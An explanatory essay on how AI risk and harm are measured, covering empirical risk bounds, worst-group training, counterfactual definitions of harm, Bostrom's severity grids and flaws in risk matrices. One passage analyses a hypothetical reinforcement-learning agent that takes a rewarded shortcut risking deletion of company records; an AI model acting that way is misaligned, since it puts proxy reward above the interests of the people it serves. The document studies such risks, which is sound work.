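Training adjusts a model to reduce its empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, a model that mislabels 300 of 10,000 training photographs has an empirical risk of 0.03.

A model that had merely memorised its training examples would have an empirical risk of zero and might fail on everything else. Vapnik therefore worked out how far apart the two risks can be. For classification, with probability at least 1 − η,

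true error rate < error rate on the sample + √[(d(ln(2m/d) + 1) − ln η) / m]

where d is the largest number of examples that this family of models could label in every possible way, a measure of its capacity to memorise. With d = 100 and η = 0.05, the last term is 25 percentage points for 10,000 examples and about 3 points for a million. This is a limit on the worst case, and the actual gap is usually smaller. It also assumes that the sample comes from the same source as the future cases.

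Vapnik's own example was the US postal service's reading of handwritten digits, where "risk" means the chance of misreading a digit. A neural network that minimised empirical risk on 9,709 digits misread 5.1% of new ones, while people misread about 2.5%. Methods that also limited the model's capacity reduced the error to about 4%.

The same form covers models that estimate probabilities. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, shows that maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting them, is empirical risk minimisation with the negative logarithm of the probability as the loss. Language models first learn this way, by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the word that came next a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave that word a probability of 1 in 100.

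### Prediction error and harm

A language model that correctly completes the recipe for a nerve agent has a lower loss than one that gets the recipe wrong. During this stage of training, loss measures how badly the model predicted the text and doesn't depend on what a reader might do with the recipe.

Wald's theory doesn't require this. The inspector's losses were in dollars, and an analyst could equally use deaths. But Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, also considered simplified losses of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, which make the risk equal to the probability of a mistake. These losses would change the inspector's best rule. If 10% of batches are bad, accepting every batch untested is wrong 10% of the time, and going by the test shell is wrong 14% of the time. An inspector who wanted the fewest mistakes would stop testing, and the average cost would rise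 from $6,800 to $10,000 a batch.

Developers sometimes assign a higher loss to more serious mistakes. Someone then has to decide how serious each mistake is, and for whom. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that approves loans. The applicant wants approval whether or not they can repay, the lender wants it only if repayment is likely, and society wants the lender to treat groups fairly. The usual loss function matches the lender's interests.

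Another problem, Varshney points out, is that the sample may come from different conditions than those in which people will use the model, and developers may have no way to know this. Even a representative sample may contain no examples of a rare kind of case, so the model's answer there depends on its built-in assumptions instead of on evidence. System B's rare disaster is an extreme example. After fifty years without a death, the system's empirical risk would be zero, although its true risk is 10 deaths a year.

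An average over many cases is also a poor guide to a few of them. If a doctor uses a model with a true error rate of 1% on only ten patients, it has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes. Otherwise, its error rate on those patients is at least 10%. Varshney thinks the largest error matters more than the average error for such uses.

### Varshney's definition of safety

Varshney's remedy was to define safety separately from risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) give a fuller version of the definition in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* and credit it to Möller and colleagues, who had proposed it for engineering in general. They define safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that people could in principle fill, for example about which cases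 a model will encounter. An unwanted event counts as harm only if its cost is above some threshold.

On this definition, minimising average loss covers only half of safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore looked at how engineers handle dangers they can't quantify, and matched their methods to machine learning. Just as an engineer can avoid using hydrogen in an airship, a developer can choose a model that people can read and remove any input with no causal connection to the outcome. Training for the worst plausible conditions is like building a bridge to carry more than the expected load. A model can also fail safely, as a fuse does, by declining to answer and passing the case to a person.

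A classifier that can decline to answer usually does so when a case is close to the boundary between two answers. This works where there are many training examples, but where there are none the boundary is little more than a guess, and the model could be wrong even about cases far from it. Varshney and Alemzadeh would therefore always send cases with unusual combinations of features to a person.

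The definition improves on average loss because a developer who used it could not call a model safe just because it did well on a sample. But it doesn't say how much extra risk is worth accepting to reduce uncertainty, so it can't rank a familiar model with a 2% error rate against a new one that probably has a 1% rate but might be much worse. Its severity threshold also excludes slight harms, however many people they affect. Varshney classed a web portal's choice of top news story as a low-stakes use where minimising average loss is enough, but a slight harm to each of a billion readers might still be a large total.

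Later researchers mostly kept the mathematics but changed the objective. In *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, a long survey of alternatives to minimising average loss, Holland and Tanabe (2021) treat the average as only one property of the losses a model produces. They attribute much of its dominance to convenience and precedent. A developer could instead minimise the median loss, penalise variation, or give extra weight to the largest losses.

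### What an average hides

Suppose 95% of a model's users belong to one group and 5% to another.

| | Errors in the larger group | Errors in the smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 1% | 40% | 2.95% |
| Even model | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A developer who minimises average error will choose the uneven model, because it makes 29,500 errors among a million users and the even model makes 40,000. But 20,000 of the uneven model's errors affect the 50,000 people in the smaller group, for whom the even model makes only 2,000.

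Many people would call that unfair, but there is also a practical objection. The average is 2.95% only while the smaller group makes up 5% of users. If its share rises above about 7.7%, the uneven model becomes worse on average too, even though neither model has changed.

Worst-group training avoids this by minimising the average loss of whichever group does worst. It is Wald's minimax rule with groups in place of states, and it would choose the even model. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested it on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). For one, Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, so that waterbirds usually appeared on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a network could do well on average using only the background.

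At first, worst-group training helped little. Large neural networks can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so the loss was close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing to improve. The failures appeared only on new images. When networks were trained to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with or without worst-group training.

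Worst-group training worked on new examples once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for instance by ending training early. One of the tasks, MultiNLI, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training, ended early: average | Worst-group training, ended early: worst group |
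|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. Stopping ordinary training early reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%, because a network that can't fit every image fails first on the rare ones, which lowers the average only slightly.

Researchers still use worst-group training and are trying to fix its limitations. It requires a group label for every training example. *ProME* (2026) trains without these labels but still needs them to choose between models and test the result. Another limitation is that a group's makeup can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that a competing method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by about 34.7% when the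 minority group's makeup shifted. In a test under changed conditions, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reported worst-group accuracy of 8% for ordinary training, 56% for worst-group training and 61% for a version that allows for such shifts.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the method to medical data rather than bird photographs, grouping patients by the combination of tests they had. The size of each group depends on which tests doctors ordered, which may change as medical practice does. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) changes the mix of training examples rather than the objective, and this also improved worst-group accuracy.

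Worst-group training has the faults of any minimax rule. If the right answer is unclear for many cases in one group, that group will always have the highest loss, and training will focus on it at the expense of the others. Worst-group training also does nothing about System B, because all of B's users face the same chance of death and no group is worse off than the rest.

### Expected reward and real consequences

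Many AI agents, which take actions as well as making predictions, learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries things out and receives a reward, a number that the developer attaches to outcomes. The usual goal is the highest expected total:

expected reward = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is expected loss with the sign reversed.

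Suppose an agent gets 1 point for doing an office task carefully and 2 points for a shortcut that has a 1% chance of deleting the company's records. If the developer sets the penalty for deletion at 50 points, the shortcut has an expected reward of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.48 points, and an agent that maximises expected reward will take it. The penalty would have to be more than 98 points for the careful method to have the higher expected reward.

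Even a penalty of 1,000 points may not be enough. An agent that tries the shortcut 50 times in training has about a 61% chance of never deleting anything, and would then learn that the shortcut is worth 2 points. The penalty affects what the agent learns only if the disaster happens in training or the developer simulates it. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passes its tests or answers that people prefer. These rewards are only proxies for good consequences, much as prediction error is a proxy for harm.

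Some recent work tries to measure the consequences themselves. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to decide whether an organisation should deploy an AI system, and splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

The average loss per mistake depends on the safeguards around the model, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure. Suppose an agent that handles refunds makes a serious mistake in 2% of requests, a separate check catches 90% of those mistakes, and each one that gets through costs $300. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $300 = $0.60 per request. Another agent makes such mistakes in only 1% of requests but has no check, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 1 × $300 = $3 per request, five times as much despite its greater accuracy.

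Srivastava credits the three-part formula to earlier work with Sah and says nobody has yet shown that the method improves decisions. The formula leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, such as when a person misuses a system that works as its developer intended. The method is for judging finished systems, so the model inside one could still have learned by minimising prediction error.

Srivastava multiplies probability by severity only where severity has a numerical unit, such as money, hours of outage or the number of people affected. For harms without a numerical unit, like damage to trust, Srivastava proposes estimating the probability that the harm reaches a given level of severity, without turning the levels into numbers and averaging them.

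## What counts as harm and how its size is measured

Before an analyst can multiply probability by severity, someone has to decide which harms to count and what unit to measure them in. Suppose one chatbot causes one death a year among its users, while another kills no one but leaves 20,000 users a year seriously distressed. An analyst who counts only deaths and injuries will find the second chatbot harmless. One who also counts distress can't compare the two without deciding how many cases of distress are as bad as a death.

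### Physical damage

Safety engineers have traditionally counted physical damage as harm. According to Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), they gave priority to people's physical health, then to property, and more recently added the environment and psychological well-being.

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, give several reasons for the focus on physical harm. Hardly anyone disputes that injuries are bad, so regulators can try to prevent them without taking a political side. Physical damage is also easier to see and measure than other kinds. Older machines could do little other harm, because most systems followed fixed rules and had few links to other systems when system safety spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation, between the 1950s and the 1980s. Engineers paid some attention to the mind, but mostly as a cause of accidents. For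 example, a cluttered cockpit display was a problem because an overloaded pilot might crash.

### Psychological harm

Fearnley and colleagues want AI safety to count psychological harm for its own sake. They define it as emotional or mental suffering or distress, from frustration to mental illness. A system is unsafe only if the risk it creates is unacceptable, so a chatbot that annoys people isn't necessarily unsafe.

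Social media is a precedent for counting psychological harm as well as physical harm. After studies linked it to depression, addiction and eating disorders, governments began to regulate for psychological harm too, and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 explicitly covers both kinds. In a 2023 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, AI chatbots gave harmful advice in response to 23% of prompts about eating disorders. Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients for Britain's National Health Service, could also cause psychological harm. If it handles all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster.

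To show that existing methods could cope, they draw a "bow-tie" diagram with an abusive chatbot reply in the middle. Causes, such as poor monitoring, go on the left, and consequences, such as distress, go on the right. Between them are the measures that could prevent the reply or limit its effects. The diagram is useful for planning safeguards, but calculating an expected loss would also require knowing how often the distress occurs and how bad it is.

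### Systemic harm

Systemic harm is damage to whole communities or institutions, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democracy. Fearnley and colleagues exclude it from AI safety and leave it to the wider field of ethical AI, mainly because safety engineers' methods can't handle it. Such harm may take years to appear, it depends on politics, culture and economics, and testers can't find it by examining a model's output. Fearnley and colleagues also worry that including it would make AI safety cover everything. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

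Fearnley and colleagues also report the case for including social and political harms in AI safety. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for an "expansive" definition of AI safety that would cover damage to democratic institutions and poor working conditions in the industry's supply chain. In *Science* the same year, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy. In their view, making AI safe includes protecting those values.

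The argument for leaving out systemic harm is that engineers can't easily assess it, but it may still be large. Leaving a harm out of an expected loss is the same as counting it as zero. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 40% of qualified applicants from a small minority and 1% of other qualified applicants. An analyst who counts only physical and psychological harm would include the applicants' distress but not the jobs they didn't get, or the effect on the minority's income over a generation.

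The boundary is also less clear than it looks. Whether Dora burns out clinicians depends on staffing and on how hospitals divide the work. These are the same sort of outside influences that are supposed to make systemic harm unmanageable. Habli, one of Fearnley's co-authors, had earlier suggested that AI safety should be "both expansive and specific". Everyone would consider the full range of harms, while engineers would apply their specialist methods to the physical and psychological ones. That arrangement seems better, provided that someone assesses the other harms.

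### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for how words about harm broaden over time. They can expand "vertically" to milder cases or "horizontally" to new kinds of case. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It expanded vertically to include single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include behavior among adults at work and online messages.

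Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has expanded vertically, from severe injury to everyday mental well-being, and horizontally, to systemic injustice and existential risk. They don't say whether this is progress. A wider concept encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with. But it has divided researchers and could make "safety" too vague to test.

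How far the concept of harm has crept depends on what is taken as the traditional definition. Fearnley and Habli include severe psychological injury in it, whereas *Risk of What?* describes the traditional concern as physical. It is also odd to class human extinction as a new kind of harm, since deaths were already counted as harm and only the number would be new. Their classification makes more sense for the other outcomes they include under existential risk, such as people permanently losing control over their own future.

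### Worse than what?

Even with an agreed list, an analyst has to separate the harm a system causes from bad results that would have happened anyway. If a patient dies after treatment but would have died just as soon without it, the treatment did no harm.

On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm. A rival view is that an action is harmful if it causes an intrinsically bad state, such as pain or disease. But a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's money has surely harmed the winner, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

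Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a formula:

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U(actual) is how well off the person is after the action, and U(default) is how well off they would have been after some default action, such as giving no treatment. The average is over the possible outcomes of the default action. If the person is better off than they would have been under the default, the harm is zero.

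The default must be chosen carefully. In an example common in this literature, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. If the default is that Batman keeps the clubs, the harm is zero.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On this definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than the outcome an alternative could have caused. In the United States, where customers normally tip, a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter. In much of Europe, where a waiter can't expect a tip, the same customer merely fails to benefit the waiter.

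Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It would hit the other car in 8 seconds, but its design allows a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob much more severely. Bob compares it with being alerted, because he believes he could have swerved around the obstacle. They don't settle the dispute, but their model shows that it is about which alternatives were available. An analyst estimating how much harm such cars do would have to decide which alternative to compare the outcome with.

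### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Two actions can have identical overall outcomes but differ greatly in how much harm they cause. In the main example in Richens and colleagues, half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it.

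| Per 1,000 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0 | 300 | 400 |

The expected loss is 200 deaths with either treatment. But Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 kills 100 people who would have lived, an expected harm of 0.1 per patient. (The figure assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered and those who would not.)

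Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. However, Treatment 2 also saves 100 more people who would otherwise have died, and a patient who doesn't know whether they are allergic has a 20% chance of dying with either treatment. To prefer Treatment 1, a doctor has to think that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Many people think so, but this is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the recovery rates. Richens and colleagues let the user choose how much weight to give harm. They multiply the expected harm by this weight and subtract the result from the patient's expected well-being, which here is the chance of recovery. Any weight above zero favours Treatment 1.

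The harder problem is measuring the harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A randomised trial would show 80% recovery for both drugs, but those results alone would be consistent with either drug killing anywhere from 0 to 200 people per 1,000 who would have lived without it. Researchers need to know how each drug works to narrow that range.

The same problem affects AI systems that learn only from actions and their outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that, for almost any such system, some change in conditions would lead it to choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining, though they don't show that such a change is likely. Using a model that other researchers had fitted to trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they also found that a slightly lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average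 improvement.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice, so on the simple counterfactual account she did not harm him. Philosophers call cases like this pre-emption.

Both research teams solve the problem by holding fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob. They compare what happened with a case where Alice leaves Bob alone and Eve still doesn't rob him. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

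Richens and colleagues let the analyst choose which facts to hold fixed, which Beckers and colleagues think gives too much freedom to produce the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried, and another kills him because the officer doesn't. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, an analyst may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, and so conclude that the officer harmed a soldier whom no rescue could have saved. Both objections seem right, and neither team has a rule that gives the intuitive answer in every case.

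AI developers could face this problem in practice. If one company's model helps an attacker, the company could argue that a rival's model would have given the same help. On the simple account, this excuse would work for every company, so none of their models would have done any harm. An analyst needs to settle the matter to work out how many deaths a particular model caused, but not to count the total.

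### People who would not otherwise have existed

The counterfactual account of harm faces the non-identity problem because large changes to a society also change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Suppose a government adopts an AI system that makes the economy richer for a century and then leaves people poorer and less free. After 150 years, perhaps nobody alive would have been born without that decision. If their lives are still worth living, none of them is worse off than they would have been, so on the counterfactual account the decision harmed none of them.

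The default level of well-being in Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm doesn't seem to solve the non-identity problem. People whose only alternative was never to exist may be well below any reasonable default, but the definition also requires that a better outcome was possible for the same person.

Expected loss has an advantage here, because an analyst can add up the poverty and early deaths in each possible future without asking whether the same people exist in both. But the difference between the totals measures how much worse one future is than the other, not how much any particular person is harmed.

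### Harms without an agreed unit

The two treatments could lead only to recovery or death, so nobody had to decide how bad each outcome was. Most comparisons are harder. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical choice between three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet active. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest still have the latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

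If doctors only count how many patients would do better or worse, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The ranking is circular because a count gives the same weight to avoiding death as to avoiding nausea. The formula in Richens and colleagues accounts for the size of each harm, and it can't produce a circular ranking if the default stays the same.

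Sawant and Stensrud would compare average well-being instead, which requires assigning every outcome a number. They try two scales that rank the outcomes in the same order.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Highly resistant infection | 3 | 1 |
| Less resistant infection | 4 | 5 |
| Latent infection | 5 | 8 |
| Cure with side effects | 9 | 9 |
| Cure without side effects | 10 | 10 |
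| **Average: strong antibiotics** | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| **Average: weak antibiotics** | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| **Average: no treatment** | 4.2 | 6.7 |

On the first scale, strong antibiotics are the best option and no treatment is the worst. The second scale reverses that order. Two doctors using different scales could agree on every probability and on how the outcomes rank, and still recommend opposite treatments.

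Health economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as less, depending on how people rate that state of health. This unit would allow a comparison of the two chatbots. If people rate a year of serious distress at 0.8, the second chatbot's 20,000 distressed users lose the equivalent of 4,000 healthy years. Someone who dies at 30 might lose 50. By this measure, the second chatbot does 80 times as much harm as the one that kills someone every year, a conclusion many people would reject.

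Some would say the rating of 0.8 must be wrong, and others would say no number of distressed people adds up to a death. Beckers and colleagues also doubt that we should always add up many people's harms, weighted by probability. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) describes a hospital that must choose between treating five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient. Doctors who predicted every outcome perfectly could still disagree about which choice does less harm.

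Life years measure only health. Suppose a medical chatbot leaks the private conversations of 100,000 people, and nobody is injured or loses money. An analyst could ask the users what they would have paid to prevent the leak. If the average answer is €10, the loss is €1 million. But if the analyst asks how much they would accept to allow the leak, the average might be €1,000, which makes the loss €100 million. Some users would refuse at any price.

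Pricing privacy by what people would pay to protect it loses some of what matters about it. Poor people can afford to pay less, so a leak of their records would count as a smaller harm than a leak of rich people's. A price also suggests that paying it makes the leak acceptable. At €10 a person, a company that saved €2 million by neglecting security would seem to have made a good decision if it leaked the records of fewer than 200,000 people. Dignity is even harder to price, because someone humiliated by a chatbot may want an apology rather than money.

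If these harms are not given a price, however, the expected loss leaves them out. An analyst can instead report them separately, as Kaplan and Garrick did with deaths and lost property, or rank them on a scale of severity. Either way, someone still has to decide how much privacy is worth giving up to prevent a death.

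## Severity scales and scope-and-severity grids

Analysts can rank harms even when they can't put a price on them. A severity scale sorts harms into levels, such as minor, severe and catastrophic, so a data leak and a train crash can go on the same scale. A scope-and-severity grid uses two rankings, one for how many people a harm affects and one for how badly it affects each of them. Both tools are easier to use than an estimate of expected loss. Problems arise when people do arithmetic with the ranks or assume that two harms of the same rank are equally bad.

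### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the size of a risk by its scope, its intensity and its probability. Scope is the number of people at risk, intensity is how badly the harm would affect each of them, and probability is the best current estimate of the chance that it will happen. Scope and intensity form a grid with six cells:

| | Endurable | Terminal |
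|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| **Local** | a recession in one country | a genocide |
| **Global** | thinning of the ozone layer | an existential risk |

A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it kills them or permanently ruins their chance of living the sort of life they want, so life in prison counts as terminal. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

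A harm can be endurable and still be unacceptable. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as a global endurable harm because humanity could eventually recover from it, although it would be terminal for the peoples it persecuted. One event can therefore belong in several cells of the grid, depending on whose loss the analyst considers.

The grid distinguishes between kinds of loss that can have the same death toll. A million deaths in separate car crashes and the extermination of a people of one million belong in different cells because the genocide also ends a people.

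The grid is much less useful for comparing cells. If one harm is at least as wide in scope and at least as intense as another, it is reasonable to call it worse, as with a genocide and a fatal car crash. But a recession affects more people than a fatal crash while affecting each of them less, and the grid gives no way to compare the two. The same is true of the chatbot that kills one user a year and the one that leaves 20,000 users distressed. Three of the 15 possible pairs of cells have this problem. Some philosophers rank the existential cell above all the others because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, but that ranking comes from an argument about value, not from the grid.

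The scope-and-severity grid leaves out probability, which Bostrom suggests adding as a third dimension. He considers a risk more serious, other things being equal, if its probability is substantial and if people's actions could change that probability a lot. The second condition seems to bear on whether a risk is worth spending money on rather than how serious it is. An asteroid would be just as dangerous if nobody could deflect it, though trying to do so would be a poor use of a safety budget.

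### Space, time and Torres's objections

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made the grid finer. It added two scopes, "trans-generational" for harms that affect humanity for many generations, and "pan-generational" for those that affect all or almost all future generations. It has three levels of severity (imperceptible, endurable and crushing). Grey and Segerie (2025) still use this grid to introduce the subject in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. The extra detail doesn't make cells easier to compare. The finer grid has 105 pairs of cells, and in 30 of them one harm is wider and the other more severe, so the share of unranked pairs rises from 20% to about 29%.

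In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) criticised an intermediate version of the grid that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008. That version already had a trans-generational scope and an imperceptible level of severity. Torres's main complaint was that personal, local and global describe how far a harm extends in space, while trans-generational also describes how long it lasts. Putting all four on one axis implies that a harm to one person can't last for generations. But a survivable mutation in someone's sperm or egg cells can pass to their descendants indefinitely, and the grid has no place for it. Ageing is also hard to classify, because it kills everyone alive without ending humanity.

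Torres also objected to the labels. In the 2008 version, "terminal" covered permanent and drastic reductions in quality of life as well as death, so people could survive a terminal harm. "Imperceptible" harms were a kind of endurable harm, so they should not have been listed as a separate level. The 2013 grid avoids the first problem by replacing "terminal" with "crushing", but it keeps the imperceptible level and still has space and time on one axis.

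Torres's replacement has separate axes for space, time and intensity, and uses "terminal" only for death or extinction. It classes ageing as global, terminal and limited to a generation, and the mutation as personal, endurable and trans-generational. This scheme is tidier, but existential risks no longer have a cell of their own. Extinction is global, terminal and permanent, while a worldwide tyranny that never ends is global, endurable and permanent, in the same cell as much milder lasting harms. Torres accepts that only the worst harms in that cell should count as existential. An analyst would still have to judge how bad a permanent harm must be, as Bostrom's word "drastically" also requires.

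The complaint about "imperceptible" seems minor, since a scale can divide endurable harms as finely as its users like.

### Sorting catastrophes by how they happen

Knowing how severe a disaster would be gives little guidance on how to prevent it. An asteroid, an engineered virus and a hostile AI system could all belong in the existential cell, but each would need a different response. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) therefore sorts global disasters by three features: the critical system that breaks down, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the human failures that allow it.

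If people fail to deflect an asteroid, the impact could throw up a cloud of dust that blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply. A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could block the sun too. A way of producing food without sunlight would help after any of the three, which an analyst studying only asteroids might not notice.

Weaponised AI is one of eight scenarios in the table. A cyberattack could travel through digital networks to hospitals, mines and power plants, and a self-copying computer worm would spread it faster. Making those networks more resilient would help whether the cause was an attack or a mistake. Human failures matter because different failures call for different precautions. A pandemic that starts because governments neglected to monitor animal diseases may be medically identical to one that starts with a laboratory leak, but better laboratory safety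 would prevent only the leak.

Avin and colleagues don't rank the scenarios, and they acknowledge that a measure that helps against several threats isn't necessarily the best one to fund. A measure that halves the probability of each of three 1 in 10,000 disasters would reduce the expected number of disasters by 0.00015. Halving the probability of a single 1 in 1,000 disaster would reduce it by 0.0005, more than three times as much.

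### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines a severity scale with a probability scale. Each cell gives a priority, often as a colour, with green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to monitor and red for risks that need action. Khlaaf's rating of a biased language model as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood could be entered in such a table. Cox (2008) notes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that organisations use risk matrices to assess risks related to terrorism, road building, office buildings and climate change, and that hardly anyone has tested whether the matrices improve decisions.

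Some matrices score each cell by multiplying its probability level by its severity level. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst loss under consideration, and the analyst divides each into five equal bands.

| | First hazard | Second hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.21 (level 2) | 0.39 (level 2) |
| Severity | 0.41 (level 3) | 0.39 (level 2) |
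| Score | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Expected loss | 0.086 | 0.152 |

The matrix ranks the first hazard higher, although the second's expected loss is almost 80% larger. The first hazard's severity is just over the line between levels 2 and 3, and the second's is just under it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards.

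Very different risks can also get the same score. If a severity of 5 means a million deaths, System A, which is certain to kill 10 people a year, scores 5 × 1 = 5, and System B, with its 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million, scores 1 × 5 = 5. Both have an expected loss of 10 deaths a year, so equal scores seem right. But a system with a 1 in 10 chance of killing a million would also score 5, and its expected loss is 100,000 deaths a year. Cox calls this range compression, and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

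Matrices do worst when the more likely hazards are less severe, which is a common pattern according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument. One example is a matrix with two bands on each axis, divided at 0.5, and a set of hazards whose probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 for both falls in the "low, low" cell and has an expected loss of 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 gets a higher rating, but its expected loss is 0.035. In this set, every hazard with the higher rating has a smaller expected loss than every hazard with the lower one. Ranking them by coin toss would be better, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

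Hazards have real probabilities and severities whether or not the analyst knows them, and a matrix can put them in the wrong order without anyone noticing. Defenders could rightly reply that nobody who knows a probability is 0.21 needs a matrix, but that doesn't solve the problem. A better reply is that wider bands would reduce it. If each level covers a factor of ten and the analyst adds the levels instead of multiplying them, two scores that differ by at least two are always in the right order, though risks with equal scores could still differ by a factor of almost 100.

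An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the published papers it examined coloured the cells of their risk matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Cox argues that nobody can assign a severity level objectively when the consequences are uncertain. If an accident would probably injure one person but might kill a hundred, one user may call it minor and another severe. The AI company that scores hazards by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability is exposed to all these problems, and users may also disagree about observability.

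### The 2026 survey of AI experts

One way to handle uncertain severity is to let people spread their answer over several levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

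The experts rated only the risks they knew about, out of 24 ranging from discrimination to weapons, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" future without new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them.

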